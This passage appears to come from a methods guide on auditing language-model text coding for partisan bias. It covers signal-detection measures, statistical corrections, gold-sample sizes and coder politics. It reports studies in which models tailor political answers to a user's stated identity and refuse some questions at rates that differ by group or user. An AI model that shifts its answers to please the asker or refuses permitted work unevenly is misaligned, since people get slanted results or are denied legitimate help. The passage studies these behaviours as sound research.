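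For the Democratic posts, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c is −(0.84 − 1.28)/2 = 0.22. For the Republican posts, d′ is 1.96 and c is −0.30. The model distinguishes civil from uncivil posts about equally well in both parties, but it labels Republican posts uncivil on less evidence. The partisan bias is the difference in c, 0.52, which accounts for nearly all of the false gap. If the model kept its sensitivity for Democratic posts but applied the Republican threshold to them, its hit rate would be 91% and its false alarm rate 22%. It would report 50% of Democratic posts as uncivil, compared with 51% of Republican posts.

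With 200 gold posts per party, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in c runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the auditor can be confident that the thresholds differ. The difference in d′ is only 0.17, with a margin of error of about 0.6, and could easily be noise. In smaller samples a rate may be exactly 0 or 1, which makes z infinite. Hubeny and colleagues replace rates of 0 with 1/(2N) and rates of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of texts used to calculate the rate.

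Researchers have used the same difference in c to measure partisan bias in people. Hubeny and colleagues asked 141 Democrats and 133 Republicans to judge 80 political headlines, half of them true. On average, their threshold for accepting a headline as true was 0.66 lower when it suited their politics. A registered report, *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, found that agreeing with a politician's statement made people much more willing to call it true (an effect of about 0.66) but only slightly better at telling true statements from false ones (about 0.08). Partisanship in people seems to act mainly on the threshold, so an auditor should check a model's threshold first.

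To measure selective processing, the auditor also has to compute the difference in c for a coder from the other side, using the same gold texts, and subtract one difference from the other.

The threshold depends on both the model and the prompt. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. In a pilot with chat messages, Claude Opus 4.6 identified at most 16% of the AI-written messages under any of five prompts. But its confidence ratings ranked a random AI message above a random human one between 69% and 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. It could distinguish the messages fairly well, but its threshold for answering "AI" was far too high.

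In a further test on open-weight models, Laubrock told the models in the prompt how common AI-written texts were. Most of the models that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, shifted their answers by more than this information justified. A researcher should therefore avoid telling a model how common incivility is, especially in one party, and should measure error rates with the exact prompt the project will use.

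These formulas assume that the scores of civil posts are as spread out as those of uncivil posts. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found unequal spreads in all three models it tested, across 168,000 trials of factual judgment, and the imbalance was greater in instruction-tuned models than is typical of human recognition memory. With unequal spreads, d′ changes when the threshold moves, so an apparent difference in sensitivity between parties may be a difference in threshold. If the auditor can get a probability from the model instead of only a label, they can avoid this problem by calculating H and F at many thresholds and comparing the whole curves.

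### Similar sensitivity, very different labels

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, three small open models from 2023 and 2024, on six tweet-labelling tasks under four prompts. Kotte reports miss and false alarm rates for two of the tasks. The d′ and c values below are calculated from those rates under the plainest prompt.

| Label | Model | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
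|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 68.4% | 23.9% | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| | Mistral | 94.9% | 60.4% | 1.37 | −0.95 |
| | Qwen | 93.5% | 53.3% | 1.43 | −0.80 |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 27.1% | 3.1% | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| | Mistral | 68.8% | 16.5% | 1.46 | 0.24 |
| | Qwen | 73.7% | 18.1% | 1.55 | 0.14 |

On hate speech, Zephyr missed hateful tweets somewhat more often than it labeled harmless ones hateful, while Mistral and Qwen labeled more than half of the harmless tweets hateful. The sample was 43% hateful, but Mistral labeled 75% of it hateful and Qwen 71%. All three models had a similar, limited ability to tell hateful tweets from harmless ones, so most of the difference between them comes from the threshold each used for calling a tweet hateful.

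A threshold does not carry over from one label to another. Mistral applied "hate speech" far too often and "offensive" a little too rarely. Choosing a model therefore also means choosing a pattern of errors, as *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues. Switching models halfway through a project can create a trend that is not in the texts.

Zephyr's estimate of the total was exactly right, at 43.0%, because its misses removed 13.6 points from the true share and its false alarms added 13.6. But because H − F was only 0.445, a true difference of 20 points between two parties would be measured as about 9, even if the error rates were the same for both.

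On a third task, the models labelled 280 tweets as against abortion, in favour of it, or neither. People had labelled 67.5% as against, while Zephyr labelled 27.9% that way and Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9%. The models labelled many of the anti-abortion tweets they missed as "neither", which Kotte calls neutrality bias. But because most of the tweets opposed abortion, the totals can't show whether the models moved tweets from both sides to "neither" at the same rate. A model that moved only anti-abortion tweets would produce a similar drop. To distinguish the two, an auditor has to calculate the share labelled "neither" separately for each side.

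None of the alternative prompts fixed these problems. One stressed safety and fairness, one described the model as a text-classification function with no opinions, and one asked it to reason briefly before answering. For Mistral, the estimated share of anti-abortion tweets ranged from 37.1% with the safety prompt to 53.9% with the reasoning prompt. The latter was the best result of any model, but it was still 13.6 points too low. The reasoning prompt also reduced Zephyr's misses on hate speech from 32% to 20%, but the misses then no longer offset the false positives, and its estimate of the total rose to 47%.

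Kotte did not break the errors down by party, and models of this size are far weaker than those of late 2026. The study is useful as a list of faults to check for, but its figures are no guide to current models. Stronger models still need checking. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025) had several models label expressions of solidarity with migrants. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, but the models' errors were systematic enough to distort the historical trends. Combining several models helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes.

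### Two ways to correct the gap

An auditor who knows H and F for each party can work backwards from the reported share, q, to the true share, p, by rearranging the formula q = F + (H − F)p:

p = (q − F) / (H − F)

This method, called the Rogan–Gladen correction, gives (0.38 − 0.10)/0.70 = 0.40 for the Democratic posts and (0.51 − 0.25)/0.65 = 0.40 for the Republican posts, which removes the false gap.

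The correction becomes unreliable when the label is rare. If 2% of posts are uncivil and the false alarm rate is 3%, most of the posts that the model labels uncivil are civil. Underestimating that false alarm rate by one percentage point would raise the corrected share by more than a point, over half of the true value. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) therefore recommends checking many texts without the property, since the false alarm rate can be estimated only from these. It also warns that the error rates must match the way a study weights its texts. If the study weights posts by views, and widely viewed posts are harder to label, error rates from an unweighted sample will give the wrong correction.

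The other method skips the error rates and adds the average difference between the human and model labels:

corrected share = model's share in all texts + average of (human label − model label) in the gold sample

In the gold sample, people labelled 80 Democratic posts uncivil and the model labelled 76, a difference of +4 in 200, or +2 points. People labelled 80 Republican posts uncivil and the model labelled 102, a difference of −22 in 200, or −11 points. Adding these differences to the model's shares gives corrected shares of 38 + 2 = 40% for Democratic posts and 51 − 11 = 40% for Republican posts.

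The auditor must do this separately for each party. Pooling the two gold samples gives an average difference of −4.5 points, which would change the shares to 33.5% and 46.5% and leave the false gap at 13 points.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method that needs no assumptions about how the model works. A bad model makes the corrected estimate less precise but does not bias it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the gold texts must not be used to build the predictions. If a researcher adjusts the prompt until it performs well on the gold sample, the model will be more accurate there than on the rest of the corpus, and the correction will be too small.

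*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced a closely related method, design-based supervised learning, for use in regressions, such as one that estimates the difference between parties after allowing for each post's year and topic. The method gives every text a corrected value. In its simplest form, this is the model's label (1 for uncivil, 0 for civil) plus, for gold texts only, the human-minus-model difference divided by the text's chance of selection. If the researcher picks 200 of 10,000 posts, that chance is 0.02, so each difference is multiplied by fifty, because each gold post stands in for fifty posts in the corpus. A civil gold post that the model labelled uncivil gets a value of 1 + (0 − 1)/0.02 = −49. This value is meaningless for a single post, but the values average out correctly. The researcher can also sample some kinds of text more heavily, as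 long as every text has a known chance of selection.

In the German study, the correction changed a substantive finding. The models' uncorrected labels overstated how often solidarity was based on group membership. After correction, compassion was the most common basis, as it was in the human labels.

### How many gold texts a party comparison needs

The corrected shares of exactly 40% depend on a gold sample that happens to match the true error rates. Real samples vary, and the uncertainty is larger than many researchers expect. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive the formulas. When the corpus is much larger than the gold sample, the variance of the corrected gap is approximately:

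V_D/n + V_R/n

Here n is the number of gold texts per party, and V is the variance of the human-minus-model difference within each party. For yes-or-no labels, V is the error rate minus the square of the average difference, which is 0.14 − 0.02² = 0.140 for the Democratic posts and 0.19 − 0.11² = 0.178 for the Republican ones. With 200 gold texts per party, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.318/200), or about ±8 points. Reducing it to ±3 points requires 0.318 × (1.96/0.03)², or about 1,350 texts per party.

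The same approach gives the margins for the alternatives:

| Method | Margin with 200 gold texts per party | Gold texts per party for a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, ignoring the model | 9.6 points | 2,050 |
| Inverting the error rates | 10.7 points | 2,530 |
| Adding the average difference | 7.8 points | 1,350 |
| Adding a tuned share of the difference | 7.1 points | 1,120 |

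Inverting the error rates does worse here than ignoring the model, because it uses the gold sample only to estimate H and F and discards the direct evidence that 40% of the gold posts are uncivil. The method makes more sense when the gold sample deliberately includes extra uncivil posts, or when the error rates come from an earlier study and there is good reason to think they still apply.

The last row uses the method from *PPI++* (2023), which gives the model's labels less than full weight if they are noisy. The best weights in this example are 0.71 for the Democratic posts and 0.62 for the Republican ones. Chen, Guo and Li's rule of thumb is that the model reduces the number of gold texts needed by a fraction equal to R², the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones. R² is 0.50 for the Democratic posts and 0.41 for the Republican ones, so a model that is right five times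 out of six reduces the human labelling needed by about 45%.

Without a correction, the results look far more precise than they are. If the model labels 10,000 posts from each party, the usual calculation gives a gap of 13 points with a margin of error of only 1.4 points, even though the true gap is zero.

Advice on the size of a validation sample usually has a different purpose. Kotte suggests that 50 to 100 texts can reveal whether a model would change a study's conclusions, and *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (2023) recommends 250 to 1,250. Fifty texts per party would leave a margin of error of 16 points on the gap in this example. That might be enough to detect an error as large as Mistral's, which overstated hate speech by 32 points, but it is not enough to establish a modest difference between parties. Two hundred texts per party are enough to show that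 the model's errors differ by party, but not to determine whether the parties themselves differ by 5 points.

Texts used to develop the prompt do not count towards these numbers. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend using 10–20% of the labelled texts to write prompts, 40–60% to choose between them, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. If a researcher tries many prompts on the same texts, the best score will be partly due to chance and therefore too high. These proportions are reasonable for estimating accuracy but wasteful for correcting a gap between parties, because a final portion of 1,350 texts per party would require at least 4,500 labelled texts per party. A better plan is to develop the prompt on a few hundred texts and save the rest of the labelling budget for the held-out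 sample. Fang and colleagues also advise stratifying the gold sample by any subgroup the study will compare, and they list free software for the corrections, including the `dsl` package for R and `ppi_py` for Python.

### Whether human labels deserve to be the standard

All of these corrections pull the results towards the human labels, including any mistakes in them. If the parties are equally uncivil but the gold coders overstate Republican incivility by 5 points, the corrected results will show a gap of about 5 points, and a larger sample will make that wrong answer look more certain. A faulty codebook also biases the results. In simulations, *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) found that an incomplete definition caused bias even when the model's own error rate approached zero, and that the statistical correction could not remove it.

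Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, question whether human labels should take precedence. They took one yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text concerns taxes or uses moral rhetoric, and drew 100 texts per study. The three authors, all doctoral students trained in political science, independently coded every text. So did 13 models, from Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the human coders' agreement averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

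People and models also had trouble with the same texts. In the more reliable studies, when two of the human coders agreed on a text, the models matched the third coder 89% of the time on average, compared with 66% when the two disagreed. Five experts also coded 20 texts each from two of the studies. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed.

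Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, each of whom coded 20 texts from one study. On these texts, which included many hard cases, the workers' average alpha with the three human coders was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models. Clarifying the codebook improved agreement far more than changing who did the coding. For one study, more explicit rules raised agreement among the three people from 0.27 to 0.64 and brought several recent models up to a similar level, although two of the weakest models did worse with the longer instructions.

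The three coders had no practice on the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably agree more. GPT-5.5 also helped write the codebooks, which might have favored the models. But the main result held in three further studies that used codebooks other researchers had written. There is good evidence that careful people and recent models reach similar levels of agreement when they follow the same written rules.

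### Why similar agreement can hide partisan errors

Similar average agreement is weak evidence of similar errors by party. In the incivility example, the model agrees with the gold labels on 83.5% of posts. A human coder with a hit rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 17.5% for both parties would have the same agreement rate. This coder would label 44.5% of each party's posts uncivil, while the model's labels produce a 13-point gap between the parties.

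Labels can be biased even if disagreements fall mostly on ambiguous texts, because that is where a party's reputation can most easily affect a label. A model could match people on every clear post, then call the doubtful Republican posts uncivil and the doubtful Democratic ones civil. If a fifth of each party's posts were doubtful, this would create a false gap of 20 percentage points between the parties' incivility rates, even though each label would look defensible on its own.

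Nakamura and colleagues checked whether crowd workers' political knowledge, news consumption or education predicted their agreement with the three coders, and found no reliable relationship after accounting for differences between tasks. They did not test whether the workers' party predicted agreement.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that crowd workers' ideology was associated with how often they labelled posts about US elections as speculation (Cramér's V of 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1). Conservatives used that label less and "hate speech" more. The analysis covers about 3,000 judgments but only 34 workers, so a few unusual individuals could have produced much of the pattern. The finding is still a reason to record the politics of the people who label a gold sample.

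### Texts without a single right label

Where several labels are defensible, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of choosing one. To estimate the share of uncivil posts, the researcher counts every ambiguous post as civil for the low end of the range and as uncivil for the high end. To avoid reading the whole corpus, the researcher uses disagreement between models as a rough guide to which texts are ambiguous. People then review a random sample, and the researcher applies the same kind of correction as before to adjust for mistakes in that guide. The random sample matters for a partisan audit because models with a shared slant may all give the same label to an ambiguous text, and a researcher who reviewed only their disagreements would miss it.

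The ranges can be wide. Nakamura and colleagues reanalysed a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue in United Nations speeches. Reviewers judged only 24 of 200 passages to be ambiguous, but choosing different defensible labels for such passages could reverse the direction of an estimated relationship. The standard correction gave a much more precise estimate because it assumed every passage had one right label.

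Ambiguous posts make comparisons between parties especially uncertain. If 32% of each party's posts are clearly uncivil and another 16% are ambiguous, each party's share lies between 32% and 48%, and the gap could be anything from −16 to +16 percentage points. Reaching either end of that range requires counting every ambiguous post from one party as uncivil and every one from the other as civil, which is the unequal treatment an audit is meant to detect. An auditor can also calculate a narrower range by assuming that the same proportion of ambiguous posts is uncivil in both parties. In this example, the gap is then zero for any proportion. The assumption is reasonable only if the two parties' ambiguous posts are similar, so the auditor should read a sample of them and report both ranges.

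Other disagreements come from carelessness or a misread rule, and a closer look can resolve them. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes a correction for gold samples in which ordinary coders label every text and an expert reviews only some. The expert's decisions are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. In simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, provided that the ordinary coders' labels were informative.

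The expert can review a larger share of the texts on which the coders disagreed, but must also review a random share of those on which they agreed. If the expert reviews one in five of the agreed texts, each one reviewed counts five times. Many projects review only disagreements, so they never discover the mistakes that like-minded coders share.

### Balancing the politics of the human coders

The simplest protection against a slanted gold sample is to recruit equal numbers of coders from each side and have at least one from each side label every gold text. The coders should work independently, without seeing the model's labels, and know only as much about the speaker as the codebook allows.

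For example, Democratic coders might label 37% of Democratic posts and 43% of Republican posts as uncivil, and Republican coders the reverse. A gold sample labelled only by Democrats would show a gap of 6 points against the Republicans. With two Democratic coders for every Republican, averaging their labels would still leave a gap of 2 points. With equal numbers of coders from each party, the average would be 40% for both parties' posts.

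Averaging removes the bias only if both sides are biased by the same amount, which an auditor cannot assume. It is therefore better to calculate the corrected gap three times, using the Democratic coders' labels, the Republican coders' labels and the average of the two. If the three results are close, the coders' politics make little difference to the comparison. If one party's labels give +6 points and the other's give −6, the human standard is in dispute, and labelling more texts in the same way will not settle the dispute.

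If three coders decide a label by majority vote, one side always has two of the votes. Using pairs with one coder from each side avoids this. A second mixed pair can then discuss the disagreements, with the party's name removed where the codebook requires blind coding. The auditor should keep the original labels after the discussion, because the agreed labels don't show whether the two sides disagreed more about one party's posts than about the other's.

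## Telling selective processing apart from other causes

A gold sample can show that a model's errors differ by party but not why, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Removing party names helps if the model relies on what it associates with those names, but not if it adapts its labels to the researcher's apparent politics or if the parties' texts really differ. Much of the evidence on these causes comes from experiments in which models gave opinions, so an auditor has to repeat the tests on the coding task itself.

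### Real differences between the texts

If one party's posts really are less civil, careful human coders will find the same gap, and the model's error rates will be about the same for both parties. Changing the party's name in a swap test will have no effect.

Unequal error rates are harder to interpret because one party's texts may be harder to code. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* offers one explanation for the models' high rate of anti-immigrant labels on comments under the CDU/CSU's videos: the videos often deal with migration policy, which attracts comments about migration from both supporters and critics.

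Suppose a model wrongly labels 20% of the harmless comments that mention migration as anti-immigrant, but only 2% of other harmless comments. If 60% of the harmless comments under one party's videos mention migration and 20% of those under another's do, the false alarm rates will be 12.8% and 5.6%. The model's labels didn't depend on the party, but the researcher still has to correct the result. To check for this, the researcher can compare error rates among comments on the same topic. If the difference between the parties disappears, the topic caused it.

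### A constant lean

A model with a constant lean differs from a nonpartisan coder by the same amount on congruent and incongruent texts. A researcher can easily mistake this lean for selective processing, as the cable news personas showed.

There is good evidence that most models lean left when they answer political questions. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 in April 2026. All six models leaned left on all three. Each model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys.

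On the Political Compass Test, the models scored between −1.23 and −0.42, on a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right). These left-leaning scores are more convincing because the test contains 36 right-wing statements and only 20 left-wing ones, so a respondent who tends to agree with everything will score slightly right of centre.

A model's description of its own politics is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models described themselves as centrist, but their answers to individual statements put them on the libertarian left.

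### Adaptation to the person asking

Törnberg and Schimmel then tested whether the measured lean depends on who is asking. They added one sentence before each question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and changed nothing else. For this test, they used the 500 Pew questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most and the other two questionnaires. The whole study included 30,990 responses.

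| Stated asker | Share of the 500 questions on which a model's answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the share with no stated asker |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative asker lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest, to 14–15%.

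Törnberg and Schimmel report that the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. The direction of this asymmetry is well supported because it appeared in every model, but the ratio means little because the shift to the left was close to zero. When they averaged four runs, the answers' average distance from Democrats' answers did not change for a progressive asker. Measured by the share of questions, which is easier to interpret, the shifts were 28 to 62 points to the right and 10 to 17 points to the left.

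Their explanation is that a bare questionnaire already implies an asker who expects left-leaning answers. On 30 of the questions, they had the models state which answer the asker wanted to hear. When no asker was specified, the models said it was the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive Democrat and 19% for a conservative Republican. But when the models described the unspecified asker, usually as a researcher or pollster, they placed that person at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. The models may have picked the Democratic answer because it was the one they would have given anyway.

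Models that leaned further left at the start also moved further right for a conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80), which Törnberg and Schimmel count as further evidence of adaptation. This evidence is weak because there were only six models and each shift is measured from the model's starting point. If the models all finish in similar places, those that start further left will tend to show larger shifts.

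A more serious objection is that a model may read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to role-play. Answers also moved to the right, though by less, when the asker claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That claim doesn't assign the model a role, so at least part of the effect is probably adaptation to the asker.

Newer models also adapt their answers to the user's politics. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, both from 2026. Depending on whether a short biography described the user as liberal or conservative, the answers differed by 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect.

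### What this means for coding prompts

These experiments asked for opinions, and a model following a codebook probably has less room to adapt its answers to the researcher. Even so, leaving the researcher's name, institution, politics and hypothesis out of a coding prompt does no harm. For example, "Label each post under the rules below" is safer than "I study how Republicans attack the press."

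The second prompt hints at both an identity and an opinion, which can have separate effects. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates them with four versions of a prompt, which contain the user's political identity, their opinion, both or neither. An auditor can copy this design to test whether a project's hypothesis affects the labels even when the prompt doesn't identify the researcher.

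The codebook's vocabulary can also signal a political side. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues replaced terms such as "undocumented migrants" with terms such as "illegal immigrants" in otherwise identical questions. In multiple-choice answers, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of the pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in at most 0.9%. If no neutral term exists, the researcher can run the same sample of texts with each side's vocabulary in the codebook and compare the labels.

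To test directly whether the model adapts to the asker, an auditor can have it code a few hundred texts from each party three times, once with a Democratic asker, once with a Republican asker and once with no stated asker. Suppose the gap in incivility between the parties is 13 points with no stated asker, 18 with a Democratic one and 4 with a Republican one. The model is then adapting, and even the 13-point gap may partly reflect an asker it has inferred. If the gap stays near 13 points in all three versions, adaptation is an unlikely cause.

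### Why a questionnaire may not predict coding

A Swiss comparison suggests that a political questionnaire may misidentify which side a default coder leans to. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared 66 models' answers to the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to find like-minded candidates, with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 models fell in a narrow cluster to the left of the parliamentary average.

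Nine leading models then voted on 48 real federal referendums from 2021 to 2026, using the summaries in the official voters' booklets. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every question in the main version, which left eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

On the questionnaire, these eight models agreed most with the left-wing parties and least with the right-wing ones. The rank correlation between a party's position from left to right and a model's agreement with it averaged −0.77. On the referendums it averaged +0.34, and most of the models agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict whether it would vote with the left or the right (a correlation of −0.25). But with only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6, so a useful relationship may still exist.

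Barmettler suggests that some models tended to reject change of any kind. Grok 4.20 voted no in 45 of the 48 referendums and Mistral Large in 40, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model with this tendency will appear to have moved to the right.

The models may also have remembered the results, since GPT-5.4 matched the outcome of 97.9% of the votes. Contrary to Barmettler's argument, memory could explain the shift towards the centre, because a model that repeats known results will agree most with the parties that usually win, and in Swiss referendums those are often centrist. The models did not do significantly worse on votes held after their release, but for some models there were only eight such votes.

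Coding a text is even less like answering a questionnaire than voting is. A questionnaire measures which policies a model endorses, while a coder has to work out what a text means. A model can endorse left-wing policies and still code a conservative manifesto accurately, as a good human coder can. A habit of answering "no" would affect coding, but a questionnaire score doesn't separate such habits from political views. The score also averages over many subjects, while a corpus may cover only one. Barmettler cites earlier work by Ceron and colleagues, in which models gave left-leaning answers on the environment and welfare but right-leaning ones on law and order.

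An auditor should measure the model's political lean on the issues in the corpus, varying both the question format and the stated identity of the asker. If the results differ on which side the model favours, the auditor cannot soundly call any content congruent for the default coder. The auditor can still report error rates by party, since this does not require knowing the model's lean.

### Party associations and human-like motives

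If a swap test on issues with reversed party positions points to learned associations, the main remedy is to remove the names. If a model's bias worked like human motivated reasoning, changing the instructions might help instead. In some experiments on people, asking participants to be even-handed weakens the effect of politicised information, while reminding them of their party loyalty strengthens partisanship. Pate and colleagues repeated four such experiments on models without personas. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to compare the models' average support for a policy in each experimental condition with the human averages.

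| Subject of the human experiment | Models with enough answers | Correlation with the human results |
|---|---|---|
| A 2007 energy law | 7 of 10 | −0.03 to 0.53 |
| Fracking and carbon nanotubes | 4 of 10 | −0.02 to 0.50 |
| Oil drilling and the DREAM Act on immigration | 4 of 10 | −0.26 to 0.31 |
| Tax cuts and an education bill | 7 of 10 | −0.02 to 0.22 |

The 22 correlations average 0.18, and only three are statistically significant. Pate and colleagues dropped the other 18 combinations of model and experiment because more than a tenth of the answers were missing in at least one condition. Whether a model answered depended partly on the prompt. In the energy experiment, Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only when the prompt stressed party loyalty, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku often failed to answer when the prompt stressed neither loyalty nor accuracy.

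These weak correlations do not rule out partisan errors, and some may be due to the design of the experiments. One loyalty prompt told participants that they would have to justify their party affiliation, which may have no effect on a model that has no party. In the fracking and nanotube experiment, the models expressed support in almost every condition, which left little variation to compare with the human results.

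The models also rated the strength of arguments, a task closer to coding. Their ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.23 to 0.52 for drilling and the DREAM Act, but not significantly for taxes or education. The models are dated, but an appeal to accuracy in a coding prompt may still not remove partisan errors, so the researcher has to test whether it does.

### Label names that override definitions

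A model may also ignore the codebook's definitions and rely on what a label's name usually means. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (November 2026) by attaching each definition to a different label. For example, if the definition of a rally now appears under "march", a coder who follows the codebook should label a rally "march". They tested Mistral-7B, a model from 2023, on 1,000 texts from each of three datasets, using ten different rearrangements.

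| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Chose another valid label | Expected match with the new definition by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News reports of US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 8.3% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 2.0% |

The last column gives the rate expected from random guessing, calculated from the number of labels in each codebook. Compared with that rate, the new definitions had little effect. On protests, the model followed them less often than random guessing would have. In a smaller test, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, followed the new definitions for 24.5% of the protest and violence reports and none of the manifesto sentences.

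The test deliberately puts a label in conflict with its definition to show which one a model follows. An ordinary codebook may contain no such conflict, and a model might reasonably treat a definition of "rally" under the heading "march" as a mistake. Even so, accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model follows the rules. When Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B further on human-labelled texts, accuracy improved in all six combinations of model and dataset. The models also kept the original labels more often in all six, but they followed the new definitions reliably more often in only one, by 2 points.

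Relying on label names instead of their definitions creates a partisan gap only if a name is more closely associated with one party. For example, a codebook might define "extremist" as rejecting the result of a lawful election, but a model might apply the label to whichever party newspapers most often call extreme. An auditor can test this by replacing the names with codes such as A and B and keeping the definitions. If the gap between the parties shrinks, the names contributed to it, and the auditor should keep the codes or choose less loaded names.

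Worked examples in the prompt can have the same effect. Mishra and colleagues improved Mistral-7B's accuracy on the violence reports and manifesto sentences by adding the most similar human-labelled texts to the prompt. Just copying the most common label among those texts achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement. If most of the "uncivil" examples come from Republicans, new Republican posts will resemble them more closely and may receive the same label. The researcher can reduce this risk by including equal numbers of civil and uncivil examples from each party.

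### Refusals that fall unevenly

A model can correctly label every text it accepts and still create a false gap between parties by refusing to label others. Suppose Republicans and Democrats each have 200 posts, 80 of them uncivil, and the model refuses to label 30 of the uncivil Republican posts. If the researcher drops the refusals, the uncivil share is 50 out of 170, or 29%, for Republicans and 40% for Democrats. The researcher can show how much the refusals matter by counting them all as civil and then all as uncivil, which gives a range of 25% to 40% for Republicans.

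Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, found that common bias measures miss differences in refusal rates. They gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused, on 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones. None of the seven measures they tested detected this difference. Several counted a polite refusal as unbiased, so including the refusals made the treatment of North Koreans look fairer.

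Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates for each group separately. Accurate rates depend on finding all the refusals. In a second set of prompts, their first search missed 20 refusals because the model had written "can't" with a curly apostrophe. As a result, the refusal rate for North Korean prompts appeared to be 1.15 times the American rate instead of 1.76 times.

A user's partisan identity can also affect how often a model refuses to answer. In the experiment by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 at first refused 25.5% of questions when the biography described a conservative user and 16.2% when it described a liberal one. For Llama 4 Scout, the rates were 13.5% and 3.1%. To check whether these refusals distorted their results, they compared answers only on questions that a model had answered for both kinds of user. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the difference between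 answers to liberals and conservatives fell only from 0.61 to 0.58 points. But under the worst assumptions about the missing answers, the difference could have been anywhere from −0.05 to 1.15.

Those refusals depended on the user, but a coding audit also needs refusal rates by the party of the text. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports refusal rates of 1% for GPT-5.5, 3% for Claude Opus 4.7, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Grok 4.3 on a test of political even-handedness. These are overall rates, and even a low rate can distort a comparison between parties if most of the refusals involve one party's texts.

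A different prompt can sometimes recover the missing labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the German referendum questions when given only a summary, but 13% when given the whole booklet. Pate and colleagues also got more answers when they asked models to give reasons. The researcher should use the new prompt for every text, because changing it only for refused texts would treat the parties differently. The researcher should also compare how often the model labels each party's texts neutral, since it can avoid a judgement that way too. Kotte's models may have done this with anti-abortion tweets.

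### Partisan information inside a model

With an open model, researchers can also look for a cause in its internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, each representing the text as a long list of numbers. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) recorded these numbers while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Tam then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate Republican from Democratic tweets using only these numbers.

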